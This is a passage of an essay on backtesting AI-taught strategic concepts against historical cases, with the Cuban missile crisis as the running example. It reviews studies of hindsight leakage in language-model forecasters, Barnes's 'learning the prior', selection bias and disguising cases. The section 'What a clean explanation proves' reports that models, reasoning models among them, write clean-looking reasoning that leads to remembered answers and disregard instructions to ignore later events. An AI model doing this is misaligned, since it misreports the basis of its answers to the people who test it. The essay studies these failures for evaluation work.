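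The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap overall, with 91 per cent closed in business but only 33 per cent in politics and geopolitics. The remaining gap was 0.010 in business and 0.111 in politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy press coverage fixes elections and wars more firmly in a model's weights than company results. The instruction works worst on the subjects that a strategy test would use. The 0.111 advantage that the models kept in politics was also larger than the 0.08 that an undecided person would gain from a drift like that of Fischhoff's students.

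The most direct evidence comes from questions settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 could have seen the answers and scored 0.136, where lower is better. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, could not have seen them and scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek 0.23, so DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. If the later questions had been harder, both models should have got worse at the same time. Only two models were compared, but the results are difficult to explain unless answers leaked from the training data.

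### What a clean explanation proves

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester might hope to find leakage by reading it. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o audit this reasoning for references to events after the as-of date. Human readers checked 36 explanations and agreed with the audit 94 per cent of the time. Under the instruction, the audit found no such references in 98.2 per cent of explanations from ordinary models and 98.8 per cent of those from reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length.

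Both groups still did better on the questions whose answers they could have seen. When the models answered directly, the remaining gap was 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for the others. When they wrote out their reasoning first, the gaps were slightly larger, at 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues suspect that training rewards reasoning models both for obeying instructions and for being right, so they learn to write acceptable arguments that lead to a remembered answer. The three reasoning models in the study might instead remember more, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

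Occasionally a model's answer visibly draws on later events. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes to ratify. More often the answer contains no clear sign of hindsight. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 4 per cent, on the grounds that such ceasefires are rare, with 10 to 20 per cent as a rough starting point. A careful person could have given the same answer in January 2023, so this one answer doesn't show whether memory lowered the figure.

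An explanation that doesn't mention later events is therefore little evidence that they didn't influence the model's forecast. A model could argue step by step from Kennedy's pledge to a 0.9 chance of withdrawal, and the argument would read the same whether or not the model's knowledge of the outcome had shaped it. To detect leakage, testers have to compare scores across many questions, as Li and colleagues did.

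### How exact a training cutoff is

Such a comparison depends on knowing which outcomes a model could have seen, and a documented cutoff is only an approximate guide. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for US economic statistics quarter by quarter. The developer gave the model's cutoff as April 2024, but its errors on most of the statistics roughly doubled over the year before that. One likely reason is that news reports appear at once, while books and academic papers follow months or years later. The model may therefore have learned little about events from shortly before the cutoff.

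Information from after a model's cutoff can also leak in. Crane and colleagues point out that newer text can slip into the training data by accident, and that the people who help refine a model after its main training know about later events. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheng and others that distinguishes a model's reported cutoff from its effective one. Li and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3.2's reported cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. If December is right, DeepSeek may have missed some of the late-2024 answers, and the comparison with GPT-5.1 would understate the leakage.

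One of the paper's examples shows how unclear the boundary can be between what a model knows and what it doesn't. The paper says Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have known whether there would be a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025. But the ceasefire began in November 2024, before the model's stated cutoff of January 2025. In its reasoning, the model cites a report of 25 November 2024, two days before the ceasefire, yet it gives a probability of only 0.45. Unless it invented the report, it seems to have had some text from that week but no firm memory of the result.

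Testers should treat the months on either side of a cutoff as uncertain. The cutoff also applies only to the training data, so a model that can search the web can still find later information. None of this matters for the Cuban missile crisis, because every ordinary commercial model has a cutoff decades after it.

### What was public on the day

The outcome is only one of the things a person on the as-of date didn't know. On the evening of 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles in Turkey would be removed. This stayed secret for years, but standard histories of the crisis now include it. A model helping the learner could mention the assurance without revealing how the crisis ended, but she would then be judging the case with information that almost nobody had at the time.

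Crane and colleagues found errors of this kind in economic data. Governments publish a first estimate of economic growth and revise it later, so a forecaster at the time sees only the first estimate. When the researchers asked Claude for the first estimate, its answers behaved like a mixture of roughly two parts first estimate to one part revised figure. Claude's training text often doesn't make clear which version an author meant, so the two have merged.

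Data from later quarters may also leak into the model's estimates. Crane and colleagues told the model not to use data from after the quarter in question, then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. If the model ignored the next quarter, its errors should not correlate with this surprise. A simple comparison found no connection. After the researchers controlled for current growth, past growth and the forecasters' expectations, each extra percentage point of surprise was associated with an estimate 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher since 1990, excluding 2020. The effect did not appear when they combined the two periods, and they call the evidence preliminary.

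They also asked the model, for each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, which month's figures were the latest available for each of 13 indicators. On 20.2 per cent of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named figures that were not yet out. When encouraged to be less cautious, the model cited old figures less often when new ones were available, but named unreleased figures more often.

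When Crane and colleagues told the model to forecast as if from a past date, it was still only about as accurate as professional forecasters, or somewhat more accurate. They think the effects of leaked knowledge and hazy recall partly cancel out. An unremarkable score therefore doesn't prove that a backtest is free of hindsight contamination. The study covers one model and only economic data.

Liu and colleagues came closer to politics. They collected about 300 unexpected events from 2007 to 2022, including disasters, elections and sports results, and confirmed that a model could recall each date when nothing restricted it. They then told it to stand 7 days, 30 days or a year before the event and asked for the date again. The question itself described the event, so the only acceptable response was to decline. These are the percentages of cases in which the models gave the true date anyway:

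| Model and prompt | 7 days before | 30 days before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given only the as-of date | 67.3 | 34.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, also told to use nothing later | 38.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked to check its own answer | 34.1 | 22.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given only the as-of date | 60.3 | 34.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also told to use nothing later | 26.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
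| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to check its own answer | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given only the as-of date | 97.4 | 96.6 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, also told to use nothing later | 97.7 | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to check its own answer | 20.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

Leakage was usually worst when the as-of date was close to the event. This is a problem for tests of strategic judgment, which tend to place the learner at the moment of decision. In the Cuban example, the as-of date is one day before the outcome.

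Self-checking helped a great deal with Gemini, but a model that declines to state a date may still lean towards the truth when asked for a probability. Cutting leakage can also make answers worse. In a separate task on share prices, an explicit instruction reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 87 to 7 per cent, but the average gap between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491.

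### Better instructions

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction itself. Their method has the model restate its as-of date in one short sentence, briefly recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years, and only then answer.

The new method helped most with questions about the consequences of later events, which the model has to answer as though those events had not happened. GPT-4o answered 50.5 per cent of these questions correctly with a plain instruction and 66.4 per cent with the new method. Adding the usual request to think step by step reduced its score to 25.1 per cent, perhaps because reasoning at length brings up more facts from after the cutoff. On simpler factual questions, the new method raised GPT-4o's score from 64.7 to 74.3 per cent but slightly lowered the score of another model, gpt-oss-120b.

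Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events since the thirteenth century, including wars and battles. They gave Llama 3.3 a cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. Its success rate rose from 72.0 to 89.5 per cent.

This is weak evidence for a test of strategy, even though the events are military. The correct answer was "no" at every cutoff tested, so a prompt that merely made the model more inclined to say "no" would also have raised the score. Denying that a battle has happened is also much easier than estimating who will win without using the known result.

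### Checking every claim

A more elaborate approach checks the date of every fact the model relies on. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, built a system called TimeSPEC for this. A model searches for web pages dated before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervisor program splits the reasons into single claims and finds out when each became public. If any claim became public after the as-of date, the system searches again and checks the new draft. A final step writes the forecast using only the case and the approved claims.

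To measure leakage, Zhang and colleagues weight each claim by its influence on the forecast:

leakage = Σ |φᵢ| · ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public after the as-of date and 0 otherwise. The claim's Shapley value, φᵢ, is its average effect on the prediction score when the claims are added one at a time in every possible order. A late claim that never changes the score therefore gets no weight.

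The evaluation of TimeSPEC covered three models and 2,769 forecasting questions. On the 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs, all taken from Autocast, searching with a date filter but no checking produced leakage of 13.1, 8.9 and 4.7 per cent. TimeSPEC reduced these figures to 1.8, 1.0 and 0.8 per cent, a cut of 83 to 89 per cent. However, a simpler method, in which the model reviewed its own answer without searching, had leakage of 1.6, 1.7 and 0.8 per cent. Compared with this method, TimeSPEC improved accuracy, mainly for Qwen3.5-35B, whose Brier score improved from 0.201 to 0.161.

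The other 827 questions were settled after every cutoff, so the models couldn't remember the answers. Date-filtered search still produced leakage of 17 to 19 per cent, because some pages carry the wrong date and others change after publication. A tester who lets an AI assistant search "only before 27 October" should expect some later material to get through.

However, both the system and its measure of success check only the claims that a model writes down. Li and colleagues found leakage even when explanations contained no late claims. The model that writes TimeSPEC's final forecast still has the outcome in its weights, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks memory without removing it. In a smaller test, they had Qwen rank shares by their returns during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, as if from 1 December 2019. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average.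 Qwen scored 0.704 with a plain instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, so the checking removed much of the apparent skill. The remaining skill might be genuine, or it might come from memory that did not appear in any stated claim.

The Autocast questions include geopolitics, but the main results combine all subjects. The separate test closest to geopolitics used 100 US Supreme Court cases. TimeSPEC roughly halved the leakage there, from 11.7 to 5.9 per cent, and accuracy hardly changed. That is encouraging for legal decisions, where most of the useful evidence is public beforehand, but less so for secret negotiations between governments.

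### Suppressing memory while the model writes

Other researchers intervene in the way the model produces text. Before writing each word or part of a word, a model assigns a score to every possible continuation. FinCAD, which Li, Wang and Ma (2026) present in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, calculates these scores twice. One set comes from a prompt with the case file, and the other comes from a prompt without it that is designed to bring out whatever the model remembers. The method then subtracts part of the second set from the first:

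adjusted score = (1 + α) · score with case file − α · score from memory

The strength of the correction, α, depends on the company and the date. It is high when the model is unusually confident about one date, which suggests that it has memorized what happened, and falls to zero when there is no such sign.

FinCAD's main test used 11 fairly small models that made simulated trades in a fund tracking the US stock market. If backtests measure skill, the models that did best on 2010–2020 data should also do best in 2025, after all the models' training cutoffs. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.779 without a remedy and 0.846 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.547 when the researchers replaced company names with placeholders, and to 0.482 when they strengthened the instruction to ignore the future. The researchers claim only partial success. FinCAD's improvement is modest and rests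 on one year of later data and a single run for each model. The correction can also damage other abilities. One model's score on school mathematics problems fell by 21.3 percentage points.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small helper models. They train one on material that the large model should forget and the other on material that it should keep, and then add the difference between their scores to those of the large model:

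adjusted score = large model's score + α · (score from "keep" − score from "forget")

This method significantly reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's recall of company mergers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. In another experiment, it weakened the model's outdated preferences between airline shares. But if the helper models predict a different answer format from the one the large model uses, their scores may not cancel properly and the correction becomes noise.

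Neither method has a published result on a political or strategic case, and both need the model's internal scores, which services that return only text do not provide. With Merchant and Levy's approach, it would also be hard to decide what to put in the "forget" pile for October 1962. Accounts of the missile crisis would belong there, but so would almost everything written since about the Cold War, because nearly all of it presupposes that the crisis ended without a nuclear war.

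## How the outcome gets into the concept and the case file

Even if the testers switch the model off before the test and choose a war the learner has never heard of, hindsight can influence her answers. Whoever shaped the concept or wrote the case file may have known how the war ended, and the concept or file may reflect that knowledge.

The war between the British and the Gurkhas, which Fischhoff used in his experiments, shows how this could happen. The Gurkhas repelled most of the British columns in the first winter but lost the war. A model might teach the learner that "a small mountain army wins the first season against an empire and then loses the war". With no country or date in it, this sounds like a general truth about endurance. If the model derived it partly from this war, the learner will read the case file, predict a British victory and be right. Her answer suggests that she has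 understood the concept, but it is almost no evidence of whether the concept would work for any other war.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued about this problem since the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers called a theory's consequence a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that predicted evidence confirms a theory more strongly than accommodated evidence does.

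On that definition every backtest is an accommodation, since all the outcomes are already on record. The philosopher John Worrall defended a more useful criterion, usually called use-novelty. Evidence meets it if the theorist didn't use that evidence to build the theory, even if it was already known. The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure in 1915, and it contained no adjustable quantity that he could have set to match. The orbit therefore supports the theory, even though the shift was known decades earlier.

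An old case can be a real test of a concept if the concept's author didn't use the case to form it. This condition, called use-novelty, makes backtests valid in principle. Testers can check this for a human author by asking what she had read and looking at her notes, but nobody can tell which of the histories in a language model's training text influenced the concept. Holding Cuba out of the lessons keeps it out of the learner's practice, but the model that formed the concept may still have used it, so it is safest to assume that it did.

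Worrall later added that evidence an author used to settle a detail of a theory can support that detail, for anyone who already accepts the general theory, without supporting the general theory itself. Suppose the model learned from Cuba that a pledge not to invade counts as "a way to claim success at home". Cuba then supports including such pledges in the concept, but not the theory that leaders back down when they can claim success at home.

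Why should it matter whether the author used the evidence? In 2004, Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, located the trouble in overfitting, which means matching the accidents in a set of data as well as its lasting patterns. A theory with enough adjustable parts can match both, and will then do worse on new cases than a simpler theory that matched less. Hitchcock and Sober float the hypothesis that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this risk. A well-known guard, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, takes the logarithm of the probability that the theory gave to the data and subtracts one point for each adjustable part:

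score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

A concept with one exception for Suez and another for Berlin would lose points for both exceptions. But nobody knows how to count the parameters of a concept stated in words. The phrase "a way to claim success at home" has no visible parameters, yet a user can stretch it to cover a pledge, a trade deal or a parade.

Some philosophers reply that neither timing nor use matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* mention Peter Achinstein, who thinks that other factors, such as how the evidence was selected, explain why predictions look so impressive. They also mention Colin Howson's "Keynesian dissolution", which draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea that people who stake a prediction on a theory usually have good reasons for it already, and that the theory's extra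 credibility comes from those reasons. On this view, a simple concept with independent support would be no weaker for having been formed after the events. If studies of pay disputes also showed that negotiators give way more readily when they can save face, Cuba could count in favour of the concept even if the model had started from Cuba.

This reply seems right, but it requires information that testers rarely have. They don't know how many alternatives the model discarded, and support that looks independent may come from books about the same few crises.

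### How many useless rules would pass

A little arithmetic shows how much those two unknowns matter. Take 20 past disputes in which withdrawal and refusal were equally likely, and a rule that is worthless, so that its predictions are no better than coin tosses. The chance that it gets at least 15 right is the number of ways to be right 15 to 20 times, divided by the number of possible results:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

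If the testers had only one rule and wrote it down beforehand, getting 15 out of 20 cases right would be fairly good evidence for it. But if a model goes through 1,000 rules that are no better than a coin flip and keeps those that get at least 15 right, about 21 will pass. If the rules are independent of one another, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one gets 17 or more right.

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 candidates are real and predict correctly three times in four. About six of these will get 15 or more right, as will about 20 of the 990 worthless ones, so a rule that passes has roughly a 23 per cent chance of being real. If independent grounds had given a single rule an even chance before the test, the same score would have raised that chance to 97 per cent, which illustrates Keynes's point. A second test supports the predictivists' point too. If all the survivors face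 20 new cases and must again get at least 15 right, about 90 per cent of those that pass will be real.

This search can happen without anyone intending it, as when a user keeps asking a model for another concept until one seems to fit. Historians and strategists also did much of the searching long ago, when they proposed rules about crises and kept repeating the ones that fit the famous cases. Those rules appear in their books far more often than the ones that failed, and a user can't find out from a model trained on those books how many rules people tried.

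The figure of 21 also holds only if the 20 cases are independent, and historical cases often aren't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in tests of AI forecasting. Many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster in September 2024 who assumed one winner had about an even chance of beating every honest rival, because honest forecasters would have averaged over both outcomes.

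Cold War crises have a hidden common factor of this kind, since none of them ended in nuclear war. A rule that both sides always stop short of nuclear war would fit every case. Suppose that the 20 cases form five groups of four, and that a rule gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. A worthless rule then passes if it gets at least four of the five groups right, which happens with probability 6/32, or about 0.19. About 188 of the 1,000 rules would pass instead of 21. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasts on several separate periods with different as-of dates, so that a single lucky assumption can't decide every result. For strategic concepts, that would mean drawing cases from more than one era and more than one pair of rivals.

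### Choosing a lesson because it helps people predict

One proposal from AI safety research would make this kind of selection deliberate. Paul Christiano suggested it under the name "learning the prior", and Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, gives a simplified version. The aim is to let people use what a machine could learn from a body of data too large for them to study. An AI system searches for a text, z, that would help people answer questions about the data. The best text, z*, is the one with the highest total of two quantities:

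z* = the z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the text z on its face. P(y | x, z) is the probability people assign to y, the known answer to question x, when they take z as true. The sum covers all the questions with known answers. People can't read every candidate text during the search, so models learn to imitate their judgments. Once the search has found z*, people use it to answer new questions, and another model learns to imitate their answers.

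In Barnes's example, people must label photographs of dogs by breed without knowing the breeds. All the huskies in the labelled photographs happen to stand on snow, so two different instructions work equally well on these photographs. One describes huskies as big, fluffy and wolf-like, and the other tells people to answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is white. Only the first will work for a husky on grass. People can't tell from the labelled photographs which instruction is better, but those who know what animals are will find the first far more plausible.

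An AI-taught concept could come from this process. The text would be a lesson on strategy, the known answers would be the outcomes of past crises, and the system would keep the lesson that led its readers to the best predictions. That lesson may contain the outcomes instead of knowledge about crises. Barnes described an extreme version on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which the text tells people to copy the output of a large neural network. People who followed it would get every known answer right but have no idea whether to trust the network on new questions. The system would reject such a text only if people's judgment that it is implausible outweighed its perfect fit to the known answers.

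For the 20 even-odds disputes, readers of a useless text give each true outcome a probability of one half, so the 20 outcomes together get a probability of (½)²⁰. Readers of a text that lists the outcomes give them a probability of 1. For the useless text to score higher under the formula, people would have to find the text with the list more than a million times less plausible. That number is reasonable, because there are about a million possible lists of 20 yes-or-no answers and only one is correct. But Barnes expects that in practice people would only say which of two texts is more plausible, and hardly anyone has a feeling for the difference between odds of a thousand to one and a million to one.

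Judges would easily spot an actual list, but a saying about mountain armies is harder to mark down. The comparison with huskies doesn't hold here. People who judge the dog instructions know about animals from sources other than the photographs, so their sense of what is plausible is an independent check. People who judge a lesson on strategy have usually heard how the famous crises ended, and hindsight makes a rule that fits those endings seem natural to them. Their plausibility judgments then draw on the same outcomes as the test of fit, so the formula counts those outcomes twice.

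Hindsight is harder to detect in a longer course. The essay *notes on learning the prior* (2022) points out that a reader can use a huge text by looking up the small part relevant to a question, as people do with Wikipedia, but can't judge how plausible the whole text is without somehow taking in all of it. If a long course on strategy has a passage for each historical situation, each passage may look sensible even though the whole course is little more than a record of what happened.

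Barnes calls the scheme a research proposal, not yet an algorithm, and doubts that text can convey everything a network has learned. She also considers giving people a neural network with notes on what its parts do. Again, checking fit alone would not reveal a false note. If someone labelled a snow detector as a husky detector, it would do just as well on the original photographs. People would have to notice that the detector ignored ears, tail and coat.

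### Cases that are famous for how they ended

A sound concept can still get a misleading score if the outcome of a case influenced its selection. Many books have been written about disputes that led to wars, and about a few that came close. Hundreds of others faded away and got only a few lines in a yearbook. A learner who opens a case file on a dispute she has never heard of can guess that it probably didn't fade away, because somebody had a reason to write it up.

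The wording of a case file can also reveal the outcome. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that historians describe events in terms of what came later. For example, nobody in 1618 could have written that the Thirty Years War had just begun. Similarly, a case file that describes 27 October 1962 as "the twelfth of the thirteen days" reveals that the crisis is about to end, and removing names and dates would leave that clue in place.

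Danto went further and imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened up to the present and can analyse all of it. He argued that even this chronicler could not say which events future historians would find significant, because their judgment will depend on things that haven't happened yet. The chronicler would have had to foresee the Revolution, and the change it brought to ideas about who may rule, to see on 14 July 1789 what the storming of the Bastille would come to mean.

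*Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested the argument on 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its posts abroad exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the published record of American diplomacy. The researchers asked how well anyone could have picked out those cables at the time. They first scored each cable on how important its author seemed to think it was, using 22 items such as its secrecy marking and whether the author requested high-level attention.

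The diplomats' judgments of importance carried some information. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. Risi and colleagues measured accuracy over the whole set with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cables that the historians chose with the share of chosen cables that the method flagged. A perfect method scores 1. The diplomats' ratings scored 0.86 on a sample with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, but only 0.05 when all the routine traffic was included.

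Then the researchers built a rough stand-in for the ideal chronicler. They trained a statistical model on the cables of 1973 to 1978, with thousands of features that included the subject matter of each message, and let it learn which ones historians had chosen. On the full set of cables from 1979 it scored about four times as high as the diplomats' ratings:

| Method | Cables flagged as historic | Of these, chosen by historians |
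|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' own ratings | 770 | 17 |
| Trained model | 200 | 27 |

Even a model trained on the historians' choices was wrong about most of the cables it flagged. But both methods did much better than chance, so the result only partly supports Danto. Some of the errors may also reflect the limited space in a printed collection, whose editors might choose only one of 50 cables that describe the same event equally well.

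The study implies that the selection of sources can bias a test of strategic judgment. If the testers build the Cuban case file from the official volume on the missile crisis and use only documents from 27 October 1962 or earlier, everything in the file will date from the right time. But the editors knew how the crisis ended when they chose which documents to print, and they were more likely to include messages that led to the settlement than those that led nowhere. The pledge would therefore stand out more clearly to the learner than it did to anyone working through all of that day's documents at the time.

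### Questions and searches that give the answer away

The question at the end of a case file can reveal the outcome as much as the file itself. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to being asked by a time traveller from 2035 whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller couldn't yet know that it was no. Real question sets have the same flaw. One used questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been final until 2036, so a forecaster who knew how the questions were selected could answer without knowing anything about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in that set, and at least 10 per cent in another, needed no forecasting for this reason.

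This flaw hardly arises for the Cuban missile crisis, since enough time has passed to check any answer. The wording of the questions is a greater risk. If the testers ask whether Khrushchev will agree to withdraw "within two days", the learner may wonder why they chose two days. People at the time had no reason to expect an answer that soon, but the question comes naturally to someone who knows that he announced the withdrawal the next day.

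Several research groups now have language models write forecasting questions from news reports, which makes this problem worse because news is mostly about things that happened. One of these questions was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that the same is true of over 90 per cent of the questions in that collection, though they admit this is a subjective judgment.

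They also measured how well answers could be guessed from the questions alone. They took a small language model from 2021, trained it on some of a collection's questions and answers, and had it answer later questions without any documents. Its training could not have covered the events. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold it got 55 and 59 per cent right. On the news-based collection its accuracy reached about 80 per cent. (The main text gives that figure for yes-or-no questions and the appendix for questions with four choices, where guessing would get 25 per cent.) Testers could run a similar check on historical cases by showing people the questions without the case files. If those people do better than chance, the wording is helping them.

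A learner or assistant who looks things up can pick up later knowledge from the search itself, and the date filters that Zhang and colleagues tested did not fully prevent this. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize of October 2024. They also point out that correct dates would not solve the whole problem, because search engines rank old pages with systems built and trained later. When they searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7" limited to the years before 2022 brought up conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" produced ordinary results about the date.

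These are single examples, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that in some of them they can only suspect that later knowledge played a part. They also don't claim to have proved that such flaws raised any published scores. But the same mechanism would affect a search for "Cuba October 1962" in a digital newspaper archive. Even if every article were authentic, the top results would be the ones that later readers found important.

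Removing every page that mentions later events, the obvious fix, can also distort the test. Suppose an article pointed to the wrong outcome when it first appeared, and its publisher later added a correction. The filter will remove the whole page because of the correction, including the misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh. The remaining pages then make the outcome look easier to foresee than it was.

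### Building a file without the ending

The first safeguard is to use only documents from the as-of date or earlier, taken from a source that nobody has edited since. For October 1962, complete issues of several newspapers would be better than a historian's selection of articles. The learner would have to read about baseball and the price of sugar and decide for herself what mattered, which is much of what a strategic concept should help with. If the collection is too large to read, a plain search that ranks documents by how often they contain the search terms would be safer than a modern search engine. Paleka and colleagues suggest this kind of search for AI forecasters, but warn that it may find much less of what the forecaster needs.

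For recent events, testers can save web pages before the outcome exists. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the company does this for its own forecasting systems. On the day it poses a question, its programs collect and store the text of every page they can find on the subject, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages. The company later tests newer systems by letting them search the stored pages offline. A first set of about 150 questions required some 1.5 million pages, and a second set of 1,500 required about 15 million. This is the company's account of its own product, but the method improves on filtering because the programs chose the pages without knowing the outcome and nobody can alter them afterwards. The method doesn't work for events that happened before somebody started saving pages, and each archive is useful only for models whose training ended before the outcome.

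Choosing the cases is harder to protect, because whoever chooses them usually knows some history. Testers could use a rule and a lottery instead. For example, they could list every dispute in which a newspaper of the time reported that a government had publicly threatened force during a given decade, then draw 20 at random. The State Department cables carry secrecy and urgency markings, so testers could also sample from those that diplomats marked urgent on the day. Someone who doesn't know how the dispute ended should then compile the file and stop reading at the as-of date, while a colleague looks up the outcome separately. This is impossible for Cuba, where everyone knows the ending, but practical for a border quarrel from the 1920s.

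All the cases should end with the same question over the same period, such as whether either side will use force within 90 days, so that the wording can't hint at the result. Most disputes come to nothing, so most cases in a fair draw probably will too. If 18 of the 20 end quietly, someone who always answers "no" will get 18 right, which makes 15 correct answers a poor score.

Finally, the testers should define the concept in writing before they draw the cases, so that nobody can stretch it to fit a case after seeing it. They should specify what counts as "a way to claim success at home" precisely enough for two people to classify the same file the same way, and state what prediction follows. They should also record how many of the model's other proposed concepts they rejected, because without that number nobody can tell whether 15 out of 20 is impressive.

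A written concept may still succeed because the model read about the test cases in training. The best protection is to keep the concept short and the list of possible cases long. One sentence can contain the outcome of the Gurkha war, but not the separate outcomes of several hundred minor disputes. If it predicts well on a random sample of those disputes, it probably describes something they share. The length limit has to cover the whole lesson, including the examples and hints, because a model could state the concept in one sentence and reveal the answers in the exercises.

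## Disguising cases and whether the disguise holds

Even a case file built entirely from documents of 27 October 1962 contains the names Kennedy, Khrushchev and Cuba, and anyone who recognises those names knows how the crisis ended. Testers can mask the case by removing or changing names, dates and other details so that readers can't recognise it. A reader who still works out which case it is has re-identified it, and can use whatever they remember about the ending.

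### The missile crisis in five disguises

The lightest disguise replaces only the names. The learner's file might begin, "On 27 October 1962, Country A's navy is stopping weapons shipments to Island C, where Country B has installed nuclear missiles," but the date alone identifies the case as the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Testers can also shift every date by the same number of days, which preserves the gaps between events. A shift of up to 180 days in either direction would put the as-of date between 30 April 1962 and 25 April 1963, and no other nuclear stand-off over an island took place around then. A much larger shift would clash with details such as the U-2 spy plane. A reader who recognises the crisis can also use the gaps. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal six days after Kennedy's televised speech about the missiles, so adding six days to the file's date for the speech gives the shifted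 date of the announcement.

Paraphrasing the whole text removes phrases that a reader might remember, but the case may still be recognizable. "A great power finds a rival's missiles on a nearby island" contains no name, date or quotation from 1962, yet the Cuban Missile Crisis is the only famous event that fits it. A paraphrase disguises a case only if several real events match the new description, which is less likely for the best-known crises because they tend to be unusual.

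A stronger mask reduces the case to its abstract structure: "One side has made a threatening move close to the other's home. The other has blocked reinforcements and offered a concession that the first side could present to its own people as a gain. Will the first side withdraw?" Many disputes fit this description, so the learner may not think of Cuba. But whoever masked the case had to decide which features of the crisis mattered. The description leaves out the U-2 and the missiles in Turkey but includes a clause about presenting a concession as a gain, which is almost the taught concept. The learner no longer has to work out how Khrushchev could claim success. If the person who wrote that clause knew that the pledge came just before the withdrawal, hindsight influenced the choice to include it.

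Finally, testers can move the case to another domain. For example, they could recast the Cuban missile crisis as a dispute between supermarkets. A supermarket chain discovers that a competitor is fitting out a store opposite its flagship, on land owned by a small family firm that the chain once tried to take over. The chain has won a court order against further deliveries to the site, and has just promised never to bid for the family firm again if the competitor leaves. Few readers would recognize the crisis in this version. However, the testers would be grading the learner's answer against what the Soviet Union did, and a competitor that faces no risk of nuclear war might act differently.

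### A space shuttle disguised as a racing car

Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin wrote the best-known case of this last type, a classroom exercise usually called Carter Racing. In the version titled *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021), BJ James has an hour to decide whether the family's team should run in a televised race. The engine has failed in seven of 24 races this season. The engine mechanic suspects that cold weather damages a gasket. The chief mechanic has plotted the failures against temperature, sees no relationship and wants to race. A finish in the top five would probably bring a sponsorship worth a million dollars a year, but another failure on television would lose it. The earlier races took place at 53 to 82 degrees Fahrenheit, and a sign across the street now shows 40.

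The text of the Carter Racing exercise never mentions a spacecraft. According to a forum post, *Carter Racing Exercise?*, students make their decision before learning that the facts mirror the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA launched Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986, although engineers feared that low temperatures would stop the rubber seals in its booster rockets from working. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

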